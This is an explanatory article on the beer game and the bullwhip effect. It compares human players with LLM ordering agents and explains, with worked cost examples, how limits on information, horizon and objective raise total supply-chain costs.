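# Short-sighted and self-interested AI agents and what they cost organisations

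## The beer game and three ways a decision can be too narrow

Organisations divide their work among departments. One buys parts, another stores them, another sells the product, and each is responsible for its own figures. Management researchers have long studied whether people who each do their own job well can still leave the organisation as a whole worse off, and since 2024 some of them have asked the same question about AI agents. An AI agent here is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that repeatedly receives a description of a situation, chooses an action and then has to deal with the result.

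Supply chains are the standard example. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, by Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), describes what Procter & Gamble executives found when they looked at orders for Pampers nappies. Babies used the nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied more than sales, and Procter & Gamble's orders to suppliers such as 3M varied more still. The company used the name "bullwhip effect" for this growth in the variability of orders from the customer's end of a supply chain to the factory's. Firms caught in it pay for surplus stock in some months and for overtime and rushed shipments in others.

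### The rules

The beer game is a classroom exercise that reproduces this situation with four players. MIT developed it around 1960 to teach management students. Later studies build on the version in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), which *Management Science* published in 1989.

Beer moves down a chain of four stages, from factory to distributor to wholesaler to retailer, and orders move up it. Each week a player receives beer from the stage above, receives an order from the stage below, and ships as much of that order as the stock allows. The player then makes the only decision in the game, which is how many cases to order. (The factory decides how many to brew.)

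The lead time, meaning the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods, is about four weeks because both the order and the beer take time to travel. It is longer if the supplier has run out. The factory always gets its beer in three weeks and has no capacity limit. A stage's supply line is the goods it has ordered but not yet received.

Each stage pays a holding cost of $0.50 a week for every case in stock and a backlog cost of $1.00 a week for every case it owes its customer. The team is judged by the total chain cost, which is the sum of both costs across all four stages over the whole game. Each stage starts with 12 cases in stock, so the chain initially pays $24 a week.

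Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The other players see only the orders from the stage directly below them, and the players may not talk to each other. In Sterman's sessions, each player put $1 into a pot, which went to the team with the lowest total cost. He told the players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock as the end approached.

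Customer demand changes only once, rising from four cases a week to eight in week 5. The retailer then sells eight cases a week but goes on receiving four, because the beer now arriving is beer it ordered four weeks earlier. Its stock falls from 12 cases to 8, to 4, to nothing, and then to a backlog of 4. If it has ordered exactly eight cases a week since the change, deliveries now match sales and the backlog stays at 4. To get back to 12 cases in stock, the retailer must at some point order 16 extra cases on top of the regular eight a week. So a sensible retailer sends the wholesaler at least one order larger than customers have ever placed in a week. The wholesaler sees only that order and has to guess whether more like it will follow.

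The usual benchmark for such decisions is the order-up-to policy, which orders just enough to bring stock plus goods on the way, minus any backlog, up to a fixed target. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) use a target of 20 units for a stage with a four-day lead time and average demand of four units a day. Of these, 16 cover demand until today's order arrives and 4 are spare. A stage with 6 units on the shelf and 9 on the way would order 5. Because the policy includes all the goods on the way, it never orders twice for the same shortage.

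### What the game is good for and what it leaves out

Researchers like the beer game because the decision is one number, the score is exact, and customer demand barely moves, so any wild swings in factory orders come from the players themselves. The game also resembles real organisations. Sterman pointed out that the team has one overall goal but divides the work among four people, each of whom sees only a small part of the system. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, gives two reasons for putting AI agents in a supply chain. It can show whether agents produce system-wide failures "that none of them intends", and decades of human results exist for comparison.

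There is some evidence that real economies show the same pattern as the game. Sterman compared his results with American production figures from 1947 to 1987 and found that output of raw materials fluctuated more than output of intermediate goods, which in turn fluctuated more than retail sales. The cause may be different, however. He did not find it credible that individual managers forget what they have on order, and thought the closer parallel was a market in which many competitors have each placed orders and nobody knows the total.

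The beer game has no prices, no bargaining and no choice of supplier, and a player cannot cancel an order or go bankrupt. Other games include some of these features. In Amar's game, the retailer buys at $100 a unit and sells at $120, starts with $2,500 and gets no credit, loses any sale it cannot fill at once, and can post public messages to the other companies. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate game to study price competition. In one round, a firm charging 40 sold all 60 units and its rival, charging 70, sold none. This cannot happen in the beer game, because every stage keeps its one customer however badly it performs. Results from the beer game are therefore relevant to jobs in which people or programs coordinate through quantities and delays, but we can learn little from them about an agent that negotiates contracts.

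### An AI agent as a player

When a language model takes over a stage, an ordinary program runs the game. Each week it sends the model a written description of the stage's situation. The program then reads the order from the model's reply, moves the beer and charges the costs.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) prints the text that its retailer agent receives. The text states the role, the goal, the two costs and the delays, then gives the current stock, the backlog, this week's customer demand, the last order placed and the last delivery received. It also has slots where the experimenters can add other items, such as the goods on order or a budget. The model must answer with a single quantity in a fixed format that a program can read. Joo and colleagues' agents return a whole number and one sentence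 of explanation. Their instructions never mention the beer game, because such a famous exercise may well appear in a model's training data.

The model usually keeps no memory from one week to the next, so its only information about the past is what the program puts in the message. In the experiment of Joo and colleagues, the message includes one line for every past day. In Amar's, it includes the last six periods but not the agents' own earlier reasoning.

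Some of these agents run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. For example, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, which lack that training.

A model also generates its words partly at random, so the same message can lead to an order of 8 one time and 12 another. Here, run-to-run variation means differences in outcome when the same agents face the same situation again. It makes a single game weak evidence. Experimenters often change the set-up in two further ways. Information sharing lets each stage see data from other stages, such as their stock or the final customer's demand. An order limit, often called a guardrail, is a fixed cap on what an agent may order or spend. Long and colleagues, for example,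 cap total spending at twice the total customer demand.

"The beer game" is by now a family of experiments, and the members differ in ways that matter:

| Study | Players | Customer demand | Length | Cost the player should minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterman | People | 4 a week, then 8 | About 36 weeks | The team's |
| Long and colleagues | AI agents | 4 a week, then 8 | 20 or 25 weeks | "your total supply chain costs" |
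| Jiang and colleagues | AI agents | Random, 0 to 8 | 20 periods | The stage's own |
| Joo and colleagues | AI agents | Random, 0 to 8 | 40 days | The whole chain's |

AI agents do produce a bullwhip effect in this game, but what we can conclude about them from that depends on what the experimenters asked for, so the last column matters most. An agent told to minimise its own cost has followed its instructions even if it does so at the expense of the chain. Long and colleagues' wording could mean either the agent's own cost or the whole chain's.

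### Information, horizon and objective

A decision can be sensible from where the decision-maker stands and still be bad for the whole, and this can come about in three quite different ways. A formula helps to keep them apart. Write $c_{k,\tau}$ for the holding and backlog cost of stage $k$ in week $\tau$. An agent that decided by pure calculation would choose this week's order so as to minimise

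$$E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H}\;\sum_{k \in S} c_{k,\tau}\;\middle|\;I_t\right]$$

This is the cost the agent expects over the next $H$ weeks, given its information $I_t$, summed over the stages in the set $S$. Information ($I_t$) is what the agent can see, horizon ($H$) is how far ahead it looks, and objective ($S$) is whose cost it counts. Neither language models nor people work through this sum. It is included only to show that any one of the three can be too narrow while the other two are fine.

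A decision can be too narrow because the people making it lack information. Stanford researchers have told a story about Volvo in which the company had too many green cars, so the marketing department ran a promotion to clear them. Factory staff had not heard about the promotion, and when they saw green cars selling well, they built more. They wanted what the company wanted and were planning ahead, but they didn't know that the promotion was driving the sales.

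A decision's horizon is too short when, for example, a plant manager postpones maintenance to meet this quarter's budget and has a breakdown in the next. The manager gave the delayed cost too little weight. Ignorance and a divided budget don't explain the mistake, because the manager knew the state of the machine and the same plant pays for both the maintenance and the breakdown. Human players of the beer game are prone to a corresponding mistake called supply-line neglect, in which they give goods on order less weight than goods on the shelf when deciding how much to order. Sterman illustrates it with a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first has not come yet and the diner is still hungry.

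(Taken literally, a very short horizon would look different. Nothing a stage orders today can arrive within the lead time, so an agent that counted only the next two weeks of its own costs would have no reason to order at all. Hardly anyone plays like that. What players do is react to today's shortage and discount the deliveries that are about to end it.)

The last way a decision can be too narrow is in its objective. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on unit prices buys a year's worth of packaging at a discount, and the warehouse has to rent extra space for it. The manager may have seen the warehouse's figures and may know the rent is coming, but it comes out of someone else's budget. A retailer in the beer game does much the same if it hoards beer so that it never pays the backlog cost, leaving the wholesaler with no stock.

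In the original game, players have limited information but share an objective. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017), which trains a program to play, therefore classes it as a cooperative problem with limited information. The money in Sterman's pot depended on the team's total, so self-interest is not the obvious explanation when one of his teams does badly.

With AI agents, limits on information, objective and horizon are easy to mix up because all three can come from the same few paragraphs of text. Jiang and colleagues test information sharing by showing every stage the stock and backlog of the others. The message with this data also includes a request to use it "to make globally optimal decisions", which the agents without shared data do not get. If costs then fall, either the added information or the changed objective could be the reason. Information and horizon can be confused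 in a similar way. If the weekly text leaves out the goods on order, an agent without memory cannot count them however far ahead it looks, and its orders may look the same as those of an agent that saw the figure and ignored it.

Long and colleagues separate the three kinds of narrowness more carefully when they train a model on the game. They can reward the model for low costs at its own stage or across the whole chain. Independently, they can judge each order by the result of the whole game or only by the costs from that week onwards. In every version, the model sees only its own stage while it plays.

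The word "myopic" obscures these differences. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* uses it for agents that give too little weight to goods in transit, which is about horizon, but also describes myopia as restricting an agent's view of the system, which sounds like it is about information. *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022) has players building up stock to serve "their own myopic forecasts and needs", where the word seems to mean little more than "local". From here on, myopia and short-sightedness refer only to horizon, meaning that an agent decides on immediate effects and neglects delayed ones. An agent that cannot see the relevant data has limited information, but that alone does not make it short-sighted. Self-interest means minimising one's own cost in a way that raises the total cost.

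## Calculating what local decisions cost the whole chain

A high total chain cost does not show that anyone decided badly. Customers may have been erratic, or the delays so long that nobody could have done much better. What a tester needs is a difference: the cost of the game as the agents played it, minus the cost of the same game with the same customers under some better set of decisions. It helps to split this difference by who pays for it:

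$$\Delta C_{\text{chain}} = \Delta C_{\text{own}} + \Delta C_{\text{others}}$$

"Own" means the stage that made the decision, and "others" means the rest of the chain. Two small invented examples show how to do the calculation and why it matters to separate "own" from "others".

### A rule that ignores the supply line

Suppose a player runs a stage with 12 cases in stock and a target of 12. Orders take three weeks to arrive. Customers have been buying 4 cases a week, and in week 1 they start buying 8. Each week the player receives a delivery, ships to customers and then orders whatever customers bought that week, plus whatever is missing from the target. This is a simplified version of the rule that Sterman fitted to his human players, and it ignores goods already on order.

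In week 1 the stage receives 4 cases and ships 8, so its stock falls to 8. The player orders 12 cases, 8 to cover sales and 4 to refill the shelf. In week 2 stock falls to 4 and the player orders 16, although last week's order already included 4 of the cases needed to refill the shelf. In week 3 the shelf is empty and the player orders 20. The large orders then arrive one after another, and stock climbs to 32. The player orders nothing for four weeks, and by week 12 the shelf is empty again.

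Under an order-up-to policy, the target has to cover both the goods in stock and the goods on order. When customers bought 4 cases a week, the target was 24, made up of 12 in stock and three weekly orders of 4. At 8 a week, it rises to 36. In week 1 the stage has 8 cases in stock and 8 on the way, so it orders 20. From then on it is 8 short of the target every week and orders 8.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
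|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, ignoring the supply line | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Stock at end of week | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Orders, order-up-to policy | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stock at end of week | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Under either rule, the stage orders 108 cases over these twelve weeks and no customer has to wait. At $0.50 per case per week, holding costs come to $82 under the rule that ignores the supply line and $60 under the order-up-to policy, so the mistake costs the stage $22.

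Ignoring the supply line costs the supplier more than it costs the customer who does it. Suppose the supplier brews a steady 9 cases a week, which is the average order under both rules, and starts with just enough stock to ship every order in full. If its customer uses the order-up-to policy, the supplier needs 11 cases at the start and pays $33 in holding costs over the twelve weeks. If its customer ignores the supply line, the supplier needs 28 cases and pays $127. The two stages together lose $116, but only $22 of that falls on the customer, so a manager who looked only at the customer's accounts would see a modest overspend.

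Stopping after twelve weeks also makes the bad rule look better than it is. The first backlog and an order of 24 cases come in week 13, and from then on an 11-week cycle repeats indefinitely. Stock swings between a backlog of 4 and a surplus of 40, even though customers keep buying exactly 8 cases a week.

The stage could have paid only $6, rather than $60, by keeping its old target of 24. It would have ordered 8 cases every week from the start, let its stock run down to nothing and still never kept a customer waiting. The 12 spare cases are a waste when customers are this regular, but the player can't know that they will stay regular. The $22 is therefore a loss compared with a sensible rule that keeps the same spare stock. The loss compared with perfect foresight is much larger, and it would be unfair to blame the player for all of it.

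### A supplier that gains while the chain loses

The player who ignored the supply line raised costs at their own stage as well as the supplier's, so self-interest cannot explain the orders.

Suppose a supplier keeps a buffer of spare stock that costs it $5 a week. If it gets rid of the buffer, some of its deliveries will be late, and it will pay $3 a week in penalties to a haulage firm whose lorries have to wait. The stages further down the chain will run short of goods, which will cost them $12 a week. The supplier will be $2 a week better off, but the chain as a whole will lose $10 a week.

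More information or a longer horizon would not change this supplier's decision, because the supplier leaves the $12 out of its calculation. Self-interest would produce a gain for the decision-maker and a loss for everyone else, but the same figures could come from a supplier that wanted to help the chain and did not know its customers were running short. The costs alone therefore cannot establish the motive.

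A payment from one stage of the chain to another is not a loss to the chain as a whole. If the $3 went to the retailer instead of an outside haulage firm, the supplier would still gain $2, but the retailer would get $3 back, and the chain would lose only $7. A tester who counts the penalties each stage pays but not the ones it receives will overstate the chain's losses.

### The best policy for the chain, and what self-interest costs

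Both examples compare a decision with an alternative chosen for convenience, but for some supply chains the best policy can be calculated. Most early work on stock control dealt with a single warehouse whose deliveries took the same time however much it ordered. *Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem* (Clark and Scarf, 1960) took up the harder case of a chain, in which a delivery also depends on whether the stage above has the goods.

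van Houtum (2006), in *Multiechelon Production/Inventory Systems*, sets out the assumptions. Demand is random but follows the same pattern for ever, lead times are fixed, and the top stage can always get raw material. The chain pays for stock wherever it lies, but pays for backlog only where the final customer is waiting. The best policy is then for every stage to order up to a fixed target, with one change in what it counts. Each stage counts its "echelon stock", which is everything on its own shelf and everything further down the chain, minus what the chain owes to final customers. It adds the goods on their way to it and orders the difference from its target.

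This wider count stops one stage's panic ordering from spreading. When a retailer orders far too much, beer moves from the wholesaler's shelf to the retailer's. The wholesaler's echelon stock stays the same, because it falls only when a final customer buys beer, so the wholesaler has no reason to order more.

Clark and Scarf also showed that the targets can come from a series of small calculations, one per stage. The first is for the retailer and assumes that the stage above never runs out. Each later calculation moves up one stage and adds the expected cost of that stage's shortages to the stages below to its own costs. The supplier with the $5 buffer left out this shortage cost.

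When demand follows a steady pattern, stages can do equally well by counting only their own stock and supply line, provided that each has the right target. So under these assumptions a chain needs no central controller or shared data, but a stage that minimises its own costs may not choose the right target.

In *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain*, Cachon and Zipkin (1999) calculated what local decisions cost the whole chain. They let a supplier and a retailer each choose the inventory target that minimises its own cost, and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of targets from which neither side gains by changing only its own. There is nearly always exactly one such pair, and it differs from the pair that minimises the chain's total cost.

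If deliveries are always on time, the retailer should stock one more case as long as the chance of needing it, times the backlog cost, is greater than the chance of not needing it, times the holding cost. It should therefore add stock until its chance of having enough equals the backlog cost divided by the sum of the two costs. With the beer game's costs of $1.00 for backlog and $0.50 for holding, that chance is two-thirds. Now suppose that a late case costs the retailer only $0.50 and costs the supplier, whose brand suffers, the other $0.50. The retailer then stops adding stock when its chance of having enough is one half, which is too low for the chain as a whole, because it pays the full holding cost but only half of the backlog cost.

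The chain's loss depends on the firms' costs. According to Cachon and Zipkin, competition raises the chain's total cost by a fraction of a percent in some settings and by an "enormous" amount in others. When backlogs cost both firms the same, the median loss in their numerical tests was 5%, and the loss was at most 8% in 95% of cases. The very large losses appeared when backlogs cost one firm more than nine times as much as the other. A firm that loses little from late deliveries keeps little stock, and its partner may be unable to compensate cheaply. Sometimes the supplier tries to, and the chain then holds more stock than it would under the best policy.

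The same pattern appears when the supplier chooses how much production capacity to build instead of how much stock to keep. Caldentey and Wein, in *Analysis of a Decentralized Production-Inventory System*, write $\alpha$ for the share of the backlog cost that the retailer bears. As backlogs become very expensive, the loss from self-interest, as a fraction of the lowest possible cost, approaches

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}-1$$

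An even split gives no loss. If one side bears 20% and the other 80%, the loss is 25%, and at 10% and 90% it is 67%. Cachon (1999), in *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Management in a Two-Echelon Supply Chain*, studied a version in which customers do not wait for out-of-stock goods, and found that the loss also ranges from very small to very large.

All of these calculations assume that firms are selfish and correctly work out which choices are best for them. They suggest that self-interest alone often raises the chain's costs only modestly. If a group of AI agents runs up three times the cost of the best policy, and backlog costs fall fairly evenly on the stages, competent self-interest is probably not the main reason.

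### Why some amplification is rational

Testers often measure the bullwhip effect as well as cost, usually by dividing the variance of a stage's orders (their average squared distance from the mean) by the variance of customer demand. A ratio above 1 is not necessarily a failure. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang argued in 1997 that the bullwhip effect can appear even if every firm in the chain behaves rationally, and they named four causes.

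Forecasting is the most important cause in the beer game. A firm that sees its sales rise expects higher sales in the coming weeks, so it orders enough to replace what it sold and to raise its stock. Firms also order in batches, for example to fill a lorry, so the supplier sees one very large order and then none for several weeks. They buy ahead when prices are low. If they expect a shortage in which the supplier will share out its stock in proportion to orders, they order more than they need. This last cause is self-interested, because whatever a firm gains by exaggerating its needs comes out of another customer's share.

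*The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, lists lead time as a separate cause because it multiplies every change in the forecast. A firm that waits three weeks for deliveries and expects to sell 4 more cases a week needs 12 more cases in its supply line. This justifies the single order of 20 in the example with the target of 36, because 8 cases cover sales and 12 go into the supply line.

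Placing an order in the beer game costs nothing, so an AI agent saves nothing by ordering in batches. The game also has no prices and no rival customers, so the only remaining causes of amplification are forecasting and delay. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), by the same four researchers, calculates how much amplification these two produce on their own.

Suppose a retailer forecasts demand as the average of the last $n$ weeks and orders up to $L$ times that forecast, where $L$ is the lead time in weeks. Each week the newest figure, $D_{\text{new}}$, enters the average and the oldest, $D_{\text{old}}$, drops out. The forecast changes by the difference between them divided by $n$, and the target changes by $L$ times as much. The retailer orders what it has just sold plus the change in the target:

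$$q = D_{\text{new}} + \frac{L}{n}\left(D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}}\right)$$

If demand in one week is unrelated to demand in another, the variance of these orders is $(1+L/n)^2+(L/n)^2$ times the variance of demand. More generally, if $\rho$ is the correlation between one week's demand and the next,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} \;\ge\; 1+\left(\frac{2L}{n}+\frac{2L^2}{n^2}\right)\left(1-\rho^{\,n}\right)$$

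This is a lower bound because a retailer that also keeps revising its safety stock adds more variation. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) derives the same expression as an equality when the safety stock is fixed.

With a three-week lead time, a five-week average and unrelated weekly demands, the ratio is $1.6^2+0.6^2=2.92$. The retailer's orders have almost three times the variance of its sales, even though it counts every case in its supply line and makes no arithmetic mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that these ratios multiply in a chain where each stage sees only the orders from the stage below, so four such stages give a factory ratio of at least $2.92^4$, or about 73. If all four stages forecast from the customers' actual purchases, the formula uses their combined lead time of twelve weeks and the ratio falls to about 17.

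The result depends on two simplifications. It treats a negative order as a free return of goods, which the beer game does not allow, but simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that this makes little difference. The choice of forecasting method matters more. Averaging demand over a longer period lowers the ratio, and a retailer that never changes its target passes on its customers' demand unaltered, so its ratio is exactly 1. The stage that kept its target at 24 passed on demand in this way when it ordered 8 cases every week.

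How much amplification is excusable therefore depends on what the agent knows. If demand is random without a trend, as in the experiments by Jiang et al. and Joo et al., an agent that knew this would have no reason to revise its target, and so no reason to amplify. An agent that has to work out the pattern from a few weeks of orders will amplify somewhat even if it reasons well.

### What to compare the agents with

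The best policy for the whole chain gives the lowest cost anyone could reasonably expect. The beer game breaks Clark and Scarf's assumptions because it charges for backlog at every stage, and in Sterman's version demand also changes permanently in week 5. A tester can instead use a computer to play the game many times with different sets of targets and keep the cheapest set. The search should use different random demand from the test. Otherwise, the benchmark benefits from knowledge of the future, as the target of 24 did when it cost only $6.

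A second comparison is with simple fixed rules limited to the same information as the agents, such as an order-up-to policy at each stage that counts only local stock and supply line. It separates two sources of excess cost that the comparison with the best policy combines. If the rules cost much more than the best policy, limited information or a poor choice of rule is expensive for the chain, regardless of who makes the decisions. If the agents cost much more than the rules, they are using their information poorly or pursuing something other than a low total cost. An even simpler rule is to order whatever the stage below has just ordered. This produces no bullwhip effect, but after a lasting rise in demand it never rebuilds the lost stock, so a tester who looked only at the variance of orders would rate it too highly.

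The last comparison is with people, and it is fair only if they play under the same rules, costs and delays. Long and colleagues used results from more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in 12 groups over three years under the same conditions as the AI agents. Students are not supply-chain managers, but the researchers cite several earlier studies in which students and managers got comparable results in the beer game.

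A tester should report all three comparisons, because agents can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose the best policy costs $400, a fixed rule $500, a team of people $2,000 and a team of AI agents $1,000. The agents cost half as much as the people, which matters to a company that now has people doing the job. But they cost twice as much as the fixed rule, which is simple enough to fit in one spreadsheet cell.

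## What people do in the same position

Human performance in the beer game is a low benchmark. In Sterman's sessions, the average team had a total chain cost of $2,028, when following a simple ordering rule could have kept it to $204.

The tenfold gap is somewhat unfair to the players because the benchmark was set with hindsight. Sterman had a computer search for the rule's cheapest settings on the same game, with the same rise in demand. The settings it found keep stock plus supply line at 32 cases (24 at the factory). That is exactly the amount in transit once customers buy eight cases a week, so it leaves nothing on the shelf. A chain that kept its starting 12 cases at every stage would have paid $24 a week, or $864 over 36 weeks. The teams' costs were a little over twice this more cautious benchmark.

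Sterman collected 48 games over four years. His players were students at MIT's management school, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and business executives, including some senior ones at a large computer company. They kept their records by hand, and he discarded every game with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 teams and 44 players. The most erratic and expensive games were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the average across all 48 games was probably a little worse than the published one.

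The games followed much the same course. The retailer ran out first, then the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory. Backlogs at a stage reached 35 cases on average, mostly between weeks 20 and 25. Then the delayed beer arrived, and stock climbed to an average peak of 40 cases. Customers had raised their orders by 4 cases a week, but the factory's orders rose by 28, from 4 to an average peak of 32.

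### The ordering rule that fits the players

Sterman suspected that the players were all using a similar rule of thumb: order what you expect to sell, then add something if stock looks low. He wrote it as

$$O_t=\max\left\{0,\;F_t+\alpha_S\left(S'-S_t-\beta\,SL_t\right)\right\}$$

Here $O_t$ is the order in week $t$, which cannot be negative. $S_t$ is stock minus backlog, and $SL_t$ is the supply line. $F_t$ is the player's forecast of the orders coming from the stage below. Each week it moves part of the way towards $D_{t-1}$, the latest order received:

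$$F_t=\theta D_{t-1}+(1-\theta)F_{t-1}$$

He then estimated the four remaining numbers separately for each player.

| Symbol | Meaning | Players' average | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | How fast the forecast follows new orders (0 = never, 1 = at once) | 0.36 | 0 |
| $\alpha_S$ | Share of the shortfall that the player orders each week | 0.26 | 1 |
| $\beta$ | Share of the supply line that the player counts | 0.34 | 1 |
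| $S'$ | Target for stock plus the counted part of the supply line, in cases | 17 | 28 (factory 20) |

The important number is $\beta$, the fraction of goods on order that a player counts. It is 1 for the order-up-to policy, which counts every case, and 0 for the invented player in the twelve-week example, who forgot each order until it arrived. The average player counted about a third, and only five players counted more than two-thirds.

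Suppose a player owes customers 10 cases, has 50 on order and expects to sell 8 next week. With the average values, the player counts only 17 of the 50 cases. That leaves an apparent shortfall of 10, and the player orders about 11 more. Under the benchmark settings, the player would order nothing, because the beer that will clear the backlog is already on its way.

The rule accounts for about 71% of the variation in players' orders, though nobody supposes that they do this arithmetic in their heads. It also helps explain why some stages reduced the swings in orders and others amplified them. The factory player in a team called Grizzly had a $\beta$ of 0 and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall every week. Beer took three weeks to brew, so this player ordered most of the missing beer three times over before any of it arrived. The distributor's orders peaked at 20 cases a week and the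 factory's at 50, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases. In the Suds team, the distributor's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, but the factory player counted the whole supply line, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

### Why players blamed the customers

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew sales climbing from 4 cases a week to a peak between 12 and 40, then collapsing. Some voiced strong disbelief when he showed them the real figures.

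The sketches were understandable, because a distributor had seen orders surge and then dry up and had no other evidence about customers. The mistake was to assume that the surge had begun outside the team. When a distributor runs out of beer, the wholesaler receives less than it ordered and orders more, so part of the surge is a response to the distributor's own shortage. Because the extra orders arrive weeks later and someone else places them, they look like a change in customer demand. In Sterman's account, people look for outside causes close in time and place to the trouble, and few of his players suggested that their own orders were responsible.

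This leads people to seek the wrong remedy. Many players said they needed better forecasts of customer demand, but even a perfect forecast would not stop a player who forgets what is on order from ordering it again.

### When everyone knows the demand

Demand changed without warning in Sterman's game, which makes some amplification rational. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed that reason for amplification by telling 44 business students at the University of Minnesota that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each number equally likely. This information stayed on the board throughout the game. Each stage could simply have passed on the orders it received.

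The bullwhip effect appeared anyway. The variance of orders increased at 82% of the links between one stage and the next. It was about 7 for customer purchases, and averaged about 11 for retailers' orders and about 58 for manufacturers'. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than stock. On average, an extra case on the shelf reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03, about an eighth as much. This suggests even greater neglect of the supply line than in Sterman's games, although the two studies used slightly different equations.

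A wholesaler who knows what customers do still doesn't know what the retailer will do, so players further up the chain may have had some reason to keep revising their forecasts. Retailers did not have that reason, but every one of them neglected the supply line too.

The bullwhip effect also persisted when players did not have to work out their supply line for themselves, because Wu and Katok (2005), in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, showed the figure on each player's screen. Neither a practice game nor ten minutes to agree on a strategy removed the effect on its own. Orders became much steadier when players first practised running all four stages and then planned together.

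### What shared stock data changed

In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue showed another 44 students a bar chart of the stock or backlog at all four stages, updated every week. The variance of orders fell by 52% for distributors and 37% for manufacturers, but by less than 10% for retailers and wholesalers.

Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players still gave the supply line too little weight. Croson and Donohue think the chart helped because a manufacturer who can see that the retailer is running out can prepare for a large order and is less likely to misread it. Shared data thus seems to have reduced one kind of narrowness, limited information, but not the short horizon. This also suggests that telling the factory about the retailer's stock helps more than telling the retailer about the factory's.

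It is less clear how much to trust this benefit. Davis, Flicker, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated ten well-known experiments, including this one, in *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*. *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) gives the details. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if sharing had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

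| Site | Players | Median order variance without the chart | With the chart | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (original) | 88 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 0.056 |
| University of Texas at Dallas | 260 | 20.5 | 17.6 | 0.221 |
| University of Wisconsin-Madison | 224 | 30.9 | 19.8 | 0.048 |

Katok and Hyndman call this a partial replication. The difference went the same way at all three sites, so the Dallas result does not contradict the Madison one, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of players. In their calculation, even the original result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, although the 2006 article reported a p-value of 0.028. The test also treats each player as a separate observation, but the four players in a chain react to each other's orders, so 88 players are closer to 22 observations.

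In *Response to Replication Report* (2022), Croson and Donohue suggest some reasons the sites might differ. Some of the Dallas students played from home, whereas those in Madison sat together in a classroom and could see that everyone had heard the same instructions. Students may also know more about supply chains than students did twenty years earlier, because they lived through the pandemic's shortages.

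The replication also shows that an average human score can be misleading. A few players at both new sites placed enormous orders. In Dallas, the mean order variance without the chart was 8,434 and the median was about 20. In Madison, sharing data lowered the median but quadrupled the mean. The median is a safer baseline for testing AI agents, because the average for human teams may mainly reflect a few extreme results.

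### Extra stock as protection against teammates

In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue, Katok and Sterman made the game easier still. They fixed customer demand at four cases every week, announced it and kept it on every screen. All the players passed a quiz on the rules. The chain started with no stock and no backlog, and four cases were due at every step. If everyone had ordered four cases every week, the players would have incurred no costs.

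None of the ten teams stayed close to that. The median team cost was $9,151 after excluding two extreme teams. In one of the excluded teams, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases in a week, but the wholesaler once ordered 30,000.

In the analysis, 72% of players ordered something other than four cases before they had seen any change in their incoming orders, deliveries or stock, and most of them ordered more. Some explained afterwards that they knew four was the right number but did not trust their teammates to order it. A wholesaler wrote, "I wanted to have a little extra inventory than what was demanded." But in a chain that starts with no stock, a player can build a reserve only by ordering more than the supplier expects, which puts the supplier into backlog, and the supplier then reacts.

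The researchers call this danger coordination risk, meaning that a player cannot be sure what rule the others are following. They tested it with three changes to the game:

| Set-up (demand always known and constant) | Typical standard deviation of orders | Median share of supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| No further help | 15.7 (retailers 3.9) | 0.08 |
| Best ordering rule announced to everyone | 5.4 (retailers 2.5) | 0.10 |
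| Rule announced, and programs that follow it play the other three stages | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| No rule announced, but each stage starts with 12 spare cases | 3.8 | 0.24 |

A player with three automated partners never faces erratic customers, so the fair comparison for the 1.7 is with the retailers' figures in the other groups.

The spare stock made mistakes less harmful, though it did not make anyone more trustworthy. A small surprise no longer pushed a stage into backlog, and the median team cost fell to $1,890. Holding 12 cases at every stage for the whole game would alone cost $1,152, so the reserve was expensive, but it cost much less than the swings it prevented.

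### Attention, distrust or incentives

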